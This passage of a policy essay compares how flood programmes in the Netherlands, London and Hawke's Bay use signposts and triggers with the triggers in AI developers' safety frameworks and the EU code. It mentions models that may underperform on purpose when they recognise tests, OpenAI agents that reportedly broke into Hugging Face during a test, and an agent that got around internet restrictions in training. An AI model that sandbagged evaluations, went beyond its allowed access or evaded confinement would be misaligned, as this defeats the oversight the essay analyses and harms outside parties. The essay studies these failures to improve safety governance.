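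These responses cause systematic errors, which don't average out as random ones do. Suppose attackers have a private tool that gets past the safeguards in 30 hours, and testers without it need 150. More teams of testers will measure the 150 hours more precisely, but they will all miss that the premise has failed. In the terms Raso and colleagues use, the measurement is precise but inaccurate. The formula for detecting a trend doesn't help, because it accounts only for random error.

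Human behaviour can affect flood signposts too. The managers of the Maeslant barrier could reduce how often it closes by raising the water level at which they close it. But the sea level would stay the same, and anyone with a gauge could check it. It is much harder to check how well an AI model would have done if it had tried, or what tools criminals have kept secret.

A developer can reduce the problem but not eliminate it. It can keep test problems secret, replace them regularly, and have outsiders run the tests, preferably people who lose nothing if the result is unwelcome. It can also look for signs that a model recognises tests, though a capable model might hide these too. The developer should record how much effort the testers made, because two days of testing gives only weak evidence about what attackers could do in two months.

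### Using several independent signposts

A developer can also rely on several signposts that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. For the premise about tools, it might use the testers' time, an outside organisation's measurements of the best public models, and the prices that criminals charge for tools. Suppose each gives a false alarm 10% of the time and misses a real change 30% of the time, independently of the others.

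| Rule for responding | False alarm | Missed alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Any one signpost reaches its trigger | 27% | 3% |
| At least two do | 3% | 22% |
| All three do | 0.1% | 66% |

A company that waits for all its signposts to reach their triggers will therefore miss most real changes. It can instead combine the first two rules by preparing a stricter safeguard when one signpost reaches its trigger and switching it on when a second does.

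These percentages assume independence. If a model does badly on purpose whenever it recognises a test, ten different tests could all miss the same change. At least one signpost should therefore not depend on how a model behaves in tests. Prices charged by criminals and investigations of real attacks both meet this requirement, but prices may reflect fraud among criminals, and an investigation begins only after somebody has noticed the attack.

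### Treating a lost measurement as a trigger

Sometimes no good signpost is left. If a tide gauge breaks while the sea is rising by 10 mm a year, engineers can spend a year repairing it and miss only about a centimetre of rise. An AI developer has much less time to replace a lost measurement, so its plan should include a rule for what to do when one is lost.

One possibility is to give each measurement an expiry date. If a signpost stood at x₀ when it was last measured reliably and doubles every T months, it will reach its trigger after

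T × log₂(trigger / x₀)

Suppose the last reliable measurement put the horizon at 4 hours, the trigger is 5.7 hours, and the horizon doubles every four months. The horizon would then reach the trigger in about two months. Without a new measurement by then, the developer can no longer assume that the signpost is below the trigger and should begin the response. It has to allow less time if a single new model could jump past the trigger.

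Tests break for many harmless reasons, so this rule could cause constant false alarms. The expiry date helps, because a brief interruption has no consequences when the last measurement was far below the trigger. The early stages of the response can also be modest, such as repairing the test and preparing a safeguard. The developer would restrict the model only if the measurement was still missing when the time for preparation ran out. This will sometimes inconvenience customers for no good reason, but without the rule, a developer could avoid every trigger by letting its tests go out of date.

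The rule also gives the developer a reason to deny that a test has stopped working, so it should define in advance what counts as a lost measurement. A measurement could count as lost if the result is above the range in which the evaluator considers the test reliable, or if reasonable scoring rules put the result on different sides of a tipping point. By either standard, the June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would count as lost for an argument that fails at 16 hours. Someone outside the company should have the authority to declare the loss, since the company's staff may prefer a doubtful measurement to none.

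## What flood programmes did when signals arrived

Even a well-chosen signpost is useless if the people who receive its signal do nothing. Since 2016 the Netherlands has had an expert group to pass on signals. The history of one of its first warnings, about sea level, now runs from 2017 to the autumn of 2026.

### The Signal Group and the six-year review

The experts form the Signal Group, which advises the Delta Commissioner. The commissioner leads the Delta Programme and makes recommendations to the cabinet. Delta Programme lists members from the weather institute, the statistics office, the environmental planning agency and the water research institute Deltares, among others. Marjolijn Haasnoot, who was lead author on Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, is a member. An official from the water ministry attends as an observer.

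Each year the group tells the commissioner whether anything has changed enough to justify altering the programme's main decisions or its regional strategies. The programme also reviews all of these every six years, whatever the group has reported. *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022), an external evaluation of the group, quotes the motto for this arrangement, "annually if necessary, every six years if possible", which makes a change of strategy between reviews the exception.

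The group's signals between 2017 and 2021 covered sea-level rise, extreme showers, river flows, subsidence, drought, heat, attitudes to climate change and COVID-19. These are topics that deserve attention rather than indicators with trigger values. The programme announced eight indicators in 2018, but the group did not monitor them systematically.

### The warning about sea level

In 2017 the group drew attention to a high-end scenario for sea-level rise by 2100, and in 2018 it warned that the rise might accelerate. Most of the danger lay after 2050. Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk report that the ministry strongly doubted whether such a weak signal justified even investigating a change to the programme's decisions. The commissioner and the ministry nevertheless agreed to respond first with research, by setting up the Sea Level Rise Knowledge Programme, and left the plan unchanged.

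The research began in 2019, when the ministry asked ENW, the network of flood-safety experts, where the tipping points in the existing regional strategies lay. The interim report, Kennisprogramma Zeespiegelstijging (2023), also asked how the country could better monitor sea-level rise to know when to act. By then the researchers had concluded that the present approach to flood safety could technically cope with at least 3 m of sea-level rise. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat says in a memo to the minister that the final phase improved insight but did not change the message.

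When the programme closed in June 2026, the minister wrote that sea-level rise would not require a decision this century on whether to keep using storm surge barriers that normally stand open. Less than three months later, on 7 September, Commissioner Co Verdaas gave him the results of the second six-yearly review. They sounded far more urgent. Continuing on the present course is not an option, according to Deltaprogramma's *Het leven in de Nederlandse delta gaat ingrijpend veranderen* (2026), which describes the main advice:

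| Subject | Advice in the 2026 review |
|---|---|
| Maeslant barrier | Start preparing its replacement now |
| Mouth of the Rhine and Meuse | Work towards a decision on a possible major intervention, which would affect the port of Rotterdam |
| Drainage | Install large new pumps at IJmuiden and later on the Afsluitdijk |
| Rivers | Widen them at bottlenecks and reserve the land soon |
| IJsselmeer | Change the water level in steps so that the lake can supply more fresh water |
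| Land use | Accept that some areas will become saltier, and farm differently in some places |

The review only advises the cabinet, and the minister had already written in June that he would put the next steps into the National Water Programme for 2028–2033. The review also leaves some choices open. Deltaprogramma (2026) explains on its page about the review that these cannot be made yet, and announces a development agenda and a knowledge agenda to prepare the large choices in time, including how to respond to extreme sea-level rise.

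The minister's letter and the review conflict less than they seem to, because the letter is about whether to give up open barriers for another kind of defence and the review is about when to start work on the next structures. But they give different reasons for replacing the Maeslant barrier. The review's announcement says preparation must start now because the climate is changing faster than expected. The minister cites the barrier's age, and the summary of the new Delta Programme, by Deltaprogramma (2026), also mentions preparing for the end of the barriers' working lives. If the barrier would have worn out anyway, the 2017 warning may have affected when preparations begin, but not whether they do.

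The extent of the Signal Group's contribution to the research is also uncertain. Some of Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk's interviewees believed that the group's warning led to the Knowledge Programme. Others said that the programme was already in preparation and that the group was one of many pushing for it.

### Delay or sound deliberation

Deliberation is the fairer description of how the Dutch have handled the barriers. If they had redesigned their coast in 2017, they would have done so based on a projection that scientists disputed, and the research that followed showed that the existing defences had a large technical margin. They also haven't missed a decision node, because the decision on replacing the Maeslant barrier isn't due until around 2030, even if Antarctic ice breaks up rapidly. Nine of the thirteen years between the first warning and that date have passed.

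The research gave the authorities less reason to postpone cheap preparations. Haasnoot and colleagues advise responding to weak signals with preparation as well as research, and the obvious preparation is to reserve land. Yet the authorities agreed only in December 2024 to update the strips of land they reserve for future dike strengthening, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat. The 2026 review still contains a request to reserve land along the rivers. The main finding about flood safety was available in 2023, so the authorities could have done at least some of this earlier.

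The timing of any change also depended more on the calendar than on the findings. The researchers were due to deliver their final results in 2026 because the review was due that year. This gave the review a solid basis, but the date would have been the same if the defences had had a margin of one metre instead of three. In that case, the commissioner could have proposed an earlier change, but no rule required him to. The Dutch experience is therefore better evidence about regular reviews than about triggers.

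Fresh water is a clearer case of delay, because in 2010 Kwadijk and colleagues had already identified it as the more likely problem. The Delta Programme's *Choosing, sharing and adapting*, the summary of the 2026 programme, puts progress towards the 2050 flood-protection goal at 82%. It puts progress on resilience to water shortages at about 10%, with a large margin of uncertainty, and reports that many planned measures are late.

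*Netherlands must double water spending, delta commissioner warns* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the government officially announced a water shortage in the summer of 2026, when the Rhine was lower than it had been for 80 years. The authorities had set aside €800 million between 2021 and 2027 for freshwater measures such as water buffers and restored bends in streams. Deltaprogramma says that the drought would have caused considerably greater problems without these measures. This is the programme's verdict on its own work, but it suggests that the delayed measures were worth having. The programme had already been warned about drought, which the Signal Group reported in both 2018 and 2020, though sea level remained the group's dominant theme.

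### Doubts about separate monitoring

Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk interviewed 15 people in and around the Delta Programme and surveyed its wider community. Six of the 15 seriously doubted that the Signal Group in its existing form added anything. Most of these six had little direct contact with it and found the programme's many advisory and monitoring bodies confusing. One said the regions could manage perfectly well without it. Another six thought it needed only small improvements, and some interviewees wanted a much stronger body. The interviewees disagreed about whether a separate group should watch for change, but nobody disputed that the programme needed some way of noticing it.

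Two thirds of survey respondents did not know the group, which one interviewee called the best-kept secret in The Hague. Only 152 people responded, about 4% of those invited, so the exact share is unreliable. If people who care about monitoring were more likely to respond, the group was even less well known than the survey suggests.

The group was also short of time and some kinds of expertise. Members did the work alongside their normal jobs, and several interviewees described it as volunteer work. One pointed out that none of the experts specialised in Antarctica, although the group's most prominent warning depended on what Antarctic ice would do. Others wanted more expertise in society and government. Survey respondents were generally satisfied with the group's latest advice but wanted it to explain what the signals meant for their region and what they should do next.

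The evaluation appeared in September 2022, and the commissioner adopted his response in March 2024. Deltacommissaris (2024) sets out the changes:

- The group remains a light advisory body for the commissioner, with its original task.
- A core group of four runs it. The three members from outside the commissioner's staff serve four-year terms, and other experts contribute to particular signals.
- It looks beyond physical changes to economic, social and political ones.
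- It relies on data that others collect and doesn't keep its own dashboard.
- It stays separate from the six-yearly review, though its advice can influence the result.

These changes are modest. The evaluators had recommended a communications employee and at least a day a week for each core member. The commissioner replied that a light group would not need much more time and that its support for public communication would stay limited. There is good reason to keep the group out of the review, since its members might otherwise have to judge conclusions drawn from their own advice. But this also means the people who know most about a signal have no formal part in deciding what to do about it.

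Arthur Petersen, who led the evaluation, became the group's chair and worked out the reforms. Susan van 't Klooster, who had assisted with the evaluation, joined the core group. Both knew the group's problems well, but someone else should judge whether the reforms have worked.

The group issued no advice for 2023. The evaluators had suggested that it could skip years in which it had nothing important to say. But that year the commissioner's staff were still discussing the group's future, and its chair was preparing to leave for a post at the UN's climate panel, so the lack of advice did not mean that nothing had happened.

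### London and Hawke's Bay

London's plan has led to a more definite change. The Environment Agency published Thames Estuary 2100 in 2012 to manage tidal flooding in London and along the estuary. The agency tracks ten indicators, including sea level, river flow, the condition of the defences and land use, and fully reviews the plan about every ten years. After the first full review, it published an updated plan in 2023 that brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. Higher walls let operators leave the barrier open on more tides, which gives engineers more time to maintain it. The plan also calls for a decision by 2040 on how to improve or replace the barrier, so that the new defences can be working by 2070.

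A review brought the deadline for raising the walls forward by fifteen years, which is the kind of correction the method is meant to produce. The new deadline applies to specific people, because the owners of riverside property are responsible for many of the walls. The walls still have to be raised, and it will become clear only in the coming decades whether the revised date was early enough and whether the owners can meet it.

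New Zealand's 2017 national guidance recommends pathways for coastal planning, with signals and triggers that councils work out with local people. The Clifton to Tangoio Coastal Hazards Strategy 2120, which covers a stretch of Hawke's Bay, was one of the first large attempts to plan this way. Panels that included residents recommended a sequence of actions for each of the most exposed places, with steps for the next 20 years, the following 30 and the 50 after that. The councils then developed triggers for moving between the steps.

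The three councils then struggled to agree which of them should lead the work and pay for it. They agreed only in 2022, after an outside review, that the regional council should take charge. Residents had helped to choose what should happen on their beaches for the next century before anyone knew who would pay for the first twenty years. The delay arose because responsibilities were divided between the councils, and a better trigger would not have shortened it.

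### Talk instead of switches

None of these three programmes has yet made a major long-term switch because a signpost reached its trigger. The Dutch answered a warning with six years of research, and the resulting review sets up further agendas. From the outside, this is hard to tell apart from putting off a decision.

Defenders of the method can reply that most of the switches are not due yet. Replacing a sound barrier fifty years early would misuse the method, and research is a sensible response to a weak signal. This is a good reply for now, but it also means there is almost no evidence about outcomes, because nobody can yet compare the date of a major switch with the date on which the old policy failed. Even if the switches come in time, a country with ordinary periodic reviews might have done the same. The hundreds of published pathways studies show that planners find the method useful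 for thinking about the future, but not that it leads them to switch in time.

IJmuiden should be one of the first real tests of whether the government can act in time, because gravity drainage there is already weakening and the replacement is known. The review calls for new pumps, and Gore-Langton cites an estimate of around €2 billion for the works, which protect some 4 million people and Schiphol airport. If the government can't install pumps in time in this straightforward case, it is unlikely to do better with the Maeslant barrier.

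### Who has to respond, and with what money

The Delta Programme prepares decisions, but the minister and other authorities make them. One interviewee told Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk that the word "signal" itself sounded noncommittal, as though you get a signal and then see what happens with it. The separation lets experts report unwelcome developments more freely, because they don't have to carry out the response. Giving these experts power over the budget might make them more cautious about what they report.

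The Dutch commissioner can take up a signal in his own advice, which the minister has to answer, as happened with the signals of 2021. This is only a partial remedy, because the minister can answer that he will do more research. A stronger rule would require him to say which response he has chosen, who will carry it out and by when, or what further evidence would change his mind. AI developers could apply this stronger rule to the managers who receive their monitoring team's reports.

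Funding is a harder problem. The Netherlands is better prepared than most countries because it has a Delta Fund for national spending on water. But according to the summary of the 2026 programme, the measures planned between 2015 and 2050 are expected to cost about €38 billion, give or take €4 billion, against a budget of about €29 billion. The province of Zuid-Holland estimates that about €40 billion is needed up to 2050 and €28 billion is available, a shortfall of €12 billion, according to Omroep Archipel's *Provincie vraagt Rijk om oplossing voor tekort van 12 miljard euro*. The province warns that dike strengthening could fall behind schedule.

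Planners can reasonably choose not to reserve money for every path on a map, because money saved for a barrier in 2080 can't pay for a dike today. But the Dutch programme is short of money for dikes and other measures it already wants. A government that can't pay for its current policy will probably find the replacement even harder to afford.

Events in the weeks after the review support this. Gore-Langton reports that Verdaas wanted spending on flood defence, fresh water and climate adaptation to rise from about 1% of national income, just over €11 billion a year, to at least 2%. In October the cabinet chose to spend more on maintaining existing infrastructure, so it is reconsidering projects in the Delta Fund, according to Westerwolde Actueel's *Onderzoek naar Lelylijn gaat door* (2026). ANP's *Karremans bezweert gepauzeerde projecten later weer te hervatten* adds that less money will go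 to water quality and drought. The minister said these were mostly regional projects that the cabinet had been contributing to, and that the regional water boards would now be responsible for them. He also promised that postponed infrastructure projects would resume later.

Maintenance is a defensible priority, since a neglected pump or lock can fail before a changing climate makes it inadequate. But the country's clearest recent signal was about drought, and the response was to shift part of the cost to someone else. A plan can record the right trigger and action and still fail because another budget item seems more pressing that year.

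### Technical and political choices

Pathways work best when everyone wants the same result and the remaining question is how to achieve it. In Rotterdam, everyone wants to prevent flooding, and engineers can work out when a barrier will no longer do so and how long a new one will take. Much of what the 2026 review recommends goes beyond such engineering questions. Verdaas says that technology alone will not be enough and that the country has to change how it lives in the delta. Gore-Langton says land use will have to change in areas including the bulb fields of the Bollenstreek, the sandy soils of the east and south, the coast of Noord-Holland, and parts of Friesland and Groningen.

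A bulb grower whose ditches are turning salty might accept every figure in the analysis and still refuse to be the one who gives way. The minister acknowledges this in his letter, writing that safety benefits society as a whole, while the burdens of any package of measures fall differently on different regions and sectors. He calls preparing for sea-level rise above all a spatial and administrative challenge, and a question of distribution. A tipping point can be used to estimate how long the people involved have to settle that question, but not to settle it for them.

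Opposed groups still gain time if they can agree on a first step, as they could around the IJsselmeer. But if they use that time only to avoid the argument, they will have fewer options when they return to it. The Dutch could reduce this risk by including the time needed for the political decision in the lead time. They would then have to start negotiating with the growers, and setting aside money to compensate them, years before salt makes it impossible to grow the present crops.

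## Triggers in AI safety frameworks and laws

In the Netherlands, experts report a signal and a minister decides how to respond, but in AI the company that built the model usually does both. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which lists the capabilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions the developer would then take. Developers can also sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

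### Four frameworks, part by part

The table compares four of these documents with the flood planners' method, part by part. The Anthropic column is based on the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The other columns use the 2025 texts of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and the EU code.

| Part | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU code |
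|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure condition | Models reach a capability threshold, such as automating AI research | A model reaches the High or Critical level in a risk area | A model reaches a "critical capability level" | The reasons for accepting a model's risks no longer hold |
| Signpost | Capability tests and the pace of progress across models | Capability tests | Regular "early warning" tests | Tests, serious incidents and changes in how people use the model |
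| Trigger | Anthropic decides that it has met the threshold | OpenAI decides that the model has reached the level, or can't rule it out | A test result reaches an alert threshold | The developer has reasonable grounds for doubt, or six months pass (for its most capable models) |
| Lead time | None stated for safeguards | None stated for safeguards | Enough to cover the wait until the next test | A safety margin of unstated size |
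| Prepared response | Plans for security, monitoring and tests of the model's aims | Safeguards before release (High) and during development too (Critical) | A response plan, which the company draws up after the alert | A new assessment, then restriction or withdrawal if the risk is unacceptable |
| Decider | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group | Internal councils | The developer, which reports to the EU's AI Office |

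Google DeepMind most clearly separates the trigger from the failure condition. Its alert means that a model may reach the critical level before the company next runs the tests. The alert therefore allows for the monitoring delay in the earlier formulas, but not for the lead time, because the company still has to write and carry out its response plan.

The EU code comes closest to imposing a duty to reassess. A developer must reopen its report on a model when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks no longer holds. Those grounds can include a serious incident with a similar model or a discovery that casts doubt on the tests, so the duty extends beyond changes in the model itself. But the developer judges whether its grounds are reasonable. Kolt and colleagues found a similar gap in the AI Act.

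### A threshold with a number

Anthropic gives figures for one of its thresholds, automated AI research. It meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is the probable cause.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined improvement of 3 × 3 = 9 times. Two normal years give 9 × 9 = 81 times, so the pace of progress has doubled when a single year gives 81 times. Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling researchers' productivity, because researchers might write code twice as fast and still wait just as long for a computer to finish an experiment.

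The pace must be double what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest pace it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

Anthropic added its reasoning for the last condition in July, after people asked about a case where AI only makes up for a slowdown. If the pace of progress would have halved without AI, but AI keeps it at its normal level, then AI has in one sense doubled it. Anthropic doesn't count this because it wants the threshold to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. That reading is sensible, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the threshold.

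### The missing lead time

The first version of Anthropic's policy had something like an early trigger. Its tests were supposed to leave a sixfold buffer in scale between the current model and a dangerous capability. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how models would improve, explaining that nobody could yet predict precisely how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its policy updates page that its tests in one risk area had not been designed to establish the buffer.

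A sixfold buffer would also have been worth less time as progress sped up. If effective scale grows 9 times a year, a sixfold increase takes

12 × ln 6 / ln 9 ≈ 10 months.

At 81 times a year, it takes about 5 months. Anthropic was right that a single fixed buffer could mislead, but uncertainty about the rate is a reason to calculate several triggers, including an early one. The current policy has none for this threshold and mentions only that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds "may be sensible".

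The reporting schedule also adds delay. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the information in it can be 30 days old on publication. Just before a new report appears, the public could be relying on information about seven months old. If capabilities double every four months, they will have grown to about 3.4 times (2^(7/4)) the level that information describes.

Updates between reports reduce this problem. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For a model it uses only internally, it must do so within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research or from pursuing harmful aims of its own. The policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

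### Triggers tied to the outside world

Most of these triggers depend on what the developer's own model can do, but some also depend on the outside world. For example, OpenAI's Critical level for cyber concerns attacks on well-protected systems, so whether a model reaches it also depends on how well people protect their systems.

Anthropic avoids part of this difficulty in its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace scarce human experts, and Anthropic suggests judging this against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. If the baseline were whatever people can obtain today, every dangerous model from a competitor would make Anthropic's own look less dangerous. A fixed baseline prevents that, but it can't show whether attackers have become better equipped since 2023.

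Anthropic's policy contains three triggers that explicitly concern the outside world, all of them about competitors. In the table, a "highly capable" model is one that meets the threshold for automated research.

| Outside development | Anthropic's commitment | Terms without a stated value |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay work as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it loses its lead | "Soon", "significant lead" |
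| All competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay work as needed until it does | "Strong arguments", "overall risk reduction" |
| A competitor adopts a much better precaution that Anthropic could afford | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying | "Significant improvement", "comparable effort" |

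OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, provided that OpenAI first confirms the change in risk and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. The framework doesn't state a trigger value for this either.

These triggers also do not cover the premise about tools in the small safety case. To cover that premise, a framework would need a provision such as "reopen the argument if outsiders can get past the safeguards in less than 40 hours".

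Anthropic has built part of what it would need to monitor such a condition. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal of finding ways past its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty combined. (A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses.) Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with bounties it ran between April and September on its safeguards against biological weapons. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. The comparison could serve as a signpost if Anthropic repeated it regularly and stated in advance which result would lead it to reopen its safety argument.

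### Thresholds and incidents in 2026

Two preset thresholds led to decisions in the second half of 2026. Incidents led to others.

| Date | What prompted the decision | Decision | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI's tests cannot rule out the Critical cyber level for GPT-6 Astra | Pause Astra work that doesn't meet new security requirements | Preset threshold |
| 18 August (announced) | OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and concern about Astra continues | Pause some training for two weeks, and keep the largest planned run on hold | Mainly an incident |
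| 1 September | Further tests convince OpenAI that Astra is at the Critical level | Require stronger safeguards and limit access to the most advanced cyber functions | Preset threshold |
| Late September | An OpenAI agent gets around internet restrictions during training | Pause training and other work on the most capable models | Incident |
| 10 November (disclosed) | Anthropic determines that it has met its threshold for automated research | Study the implications and publish further reports | Preset threshold |

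OpenAI acted on the first threshold while it still called its assessment preliminary and before it had classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It took the same approach in 2025, when its models began to show advanced abilities in biology. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports the final decision, 25 days after the first warning. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

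Acting on "cannot rule out" is a good rule because it makes uncertainty a reason to prepare. Yet although OpenAI had begun to strengthen its security while developing Astra, the new protections were not ready for all the work on the model. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that Astra work was still on hold on 18 August, until OpenAI could move it to the more secure systems. OpenAI had not allowed enough lead time, and an earlier trigger might have made the pause unnecessary.

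The training pause announced on 18 August is harder to classify. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to complete a test. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI maintained its new measures were not only a response to that attack. Astra was also a separate model that took no part in the attack. But Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that the attack made the company realise its safety assumptions were not strong enough. That is close to the planners' definition of a reason for reassessment, although OpenAI did not discover the problem through a preset threshold.

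In September, OpenAI paused training again after an agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet, according to the Press Trust of India. The framework's thresholds measure a model's capabilities, but both incidents concerned what agents did and how well OpenAI confined them. A second kind of signpost, such as the number of times agents leave their permitted area, could cover such incidents. OpenAI now has some of the necessary monitoring, which should give an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. It could also set the number of alerts that would stop a training run.

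In response, OpenAI rewrote the framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. New evidence can justify such a revision, but the company was also changing its limits just as they began to restrict it. It was also somewhat unclear who inside OpenAI was responsible for applying them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team remains.

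### Anthropic meets its threshold by forecast

Anthropic's decision in November depended on a forecast. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the decision through the documents the company filed before going public. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 9 November it published its view that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day it disclosed that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

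These two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about a trend. The policy allows Anthropic to count a doubling that it "observes or expects". Zinner considers this reasonable because test scores appear only after the research that produced the model, so a company that waits for them to confirm an acceleration will decide too late. Flood planners also act on forecasts when a replacement takes a long time to build.

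The disadvantage is that outsiders can't check the forecast. The filing doesn't specify which future models the forecast covers, how much acceleration Anthropic expects, or when. Anthropic also prevented METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

Outsiders with more access had already found the threshold difficult to apply. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold then. Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the unredacted report, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not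 been crossed.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's November estimate of the acceleration as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval, so the measurement can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it, and the company still has to use its judgement despite having a numerical trigger. It could have limited that judgement by stating in advance that it would begin its response when the estimate reached 1.5 or when the interval first included 2.

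Anthropic's planned responses include ambitious security research, complete logs of important development work, systematic tests of its models' aims, and externally reviewed reports on all of these. Its automated search for weaknesses in its safeguards was already working. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy the day before its shares began trading.

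None of this necessarily slows development. Meeting the threshold makes the first competitor commitment relevant, which requires a delay only if no competitor will soon have a similar model. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028, so Anthropic could probably argue that it doesn't have a clear lead.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's earlier policy placed a stronger obligation on the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company had promised to pause if it could not put adequate precautions in place before its models reached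 the next capability level.

Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It would still "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company blamed the speed of AI development and the lack of agreement on federal regulation.

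The argument for a binding pledge is that a company will find it hardest to stop when it most needs to. By the time a test result arrives, the company has spent heavily on the model, customers are waiting and a competitor may be about to release its own. People who decide before they have a particular model to defend can weigh the danger more calmly. A rule also gives employees something definite to cite when their managers want to go ahead.

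Others may rely on the pledge as well. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people made decisions based on Anthropic's promises, and that breaking them makes future coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. He credits the company for admitting the change in advance. He also credits the earlier policy with results including stronger safeguards and similar frameworks at OpenAI and DeepMind. In a second post with the same title, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

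#### Thresholds that turn out to be wrong

Anthropic's history supports the objection that binding triggers can lock in a mistaken threshold. Its first policy required stricter safeguards once a model showed an early ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. By October 2024, Anthropic had concluded that this level of ability did not justify those safeguards, so it turned the threshold into a checkpoint at which it would run more tests and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. If the original trigger had been impossible to change, the company would have spent money and effort on the wrong problem.

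This is a good argument for allowing corrections, but not for letting a company make them whenever it likes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and two of them changed the threshold for automated research. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors. Anthropic has to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

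A developer could make a binding trigger easier to tighten than to relax. Anthropic, for example, might publish any relaxation three months before it takes effect and apply the old threshold until then. It could still correct a mistake, but it couldn't remove a limit just as a model was about to exceed it.

#### Whether one company's pause helps

Anthropic gave a different reason for its revision. It argued that if one developer paused to improve its precautions while others continued, those with the weakest precautions would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It conceded that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

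Anthropic's chief executive still calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he wants the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic would support a pause if several leading developers in several countries agreed to stop under the same conditions. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubts that the company's call to slow down is genuine.

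The argument is strongest when applied to a long pause in a race where the greatest danger comes from whoever builds the most powerful system. It is much weaker when a company's own systems are causing the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and pausing similar agents reduced the risk from them regardless of what Anthropic or Google did. OpenAI's two-week pause also shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work alone for a short time, but not that it could do so for a year.

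The argument also applies mainly to pauses. Flood planners distinguish four types of response, and several of them can let development continue. A company could bind itself to publicly announce within a week that it has reached a threshold, or to give outside reviewers its forecasts, without falling far behind its competitors.

For triggers that require a pause, a law could apply the same limit to every developer in a country. Amodei proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits to prevent full self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace. OpenAI likewise says, in a report quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation and that democratic governments must set the rules. A national law would still leave foreign competitors free to continue. But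 if both companies mean what they say, they object only to binding themselves alone, and they should be willing to help lawmakers put numbers on the limits.

### Triggers that other organisations can't use

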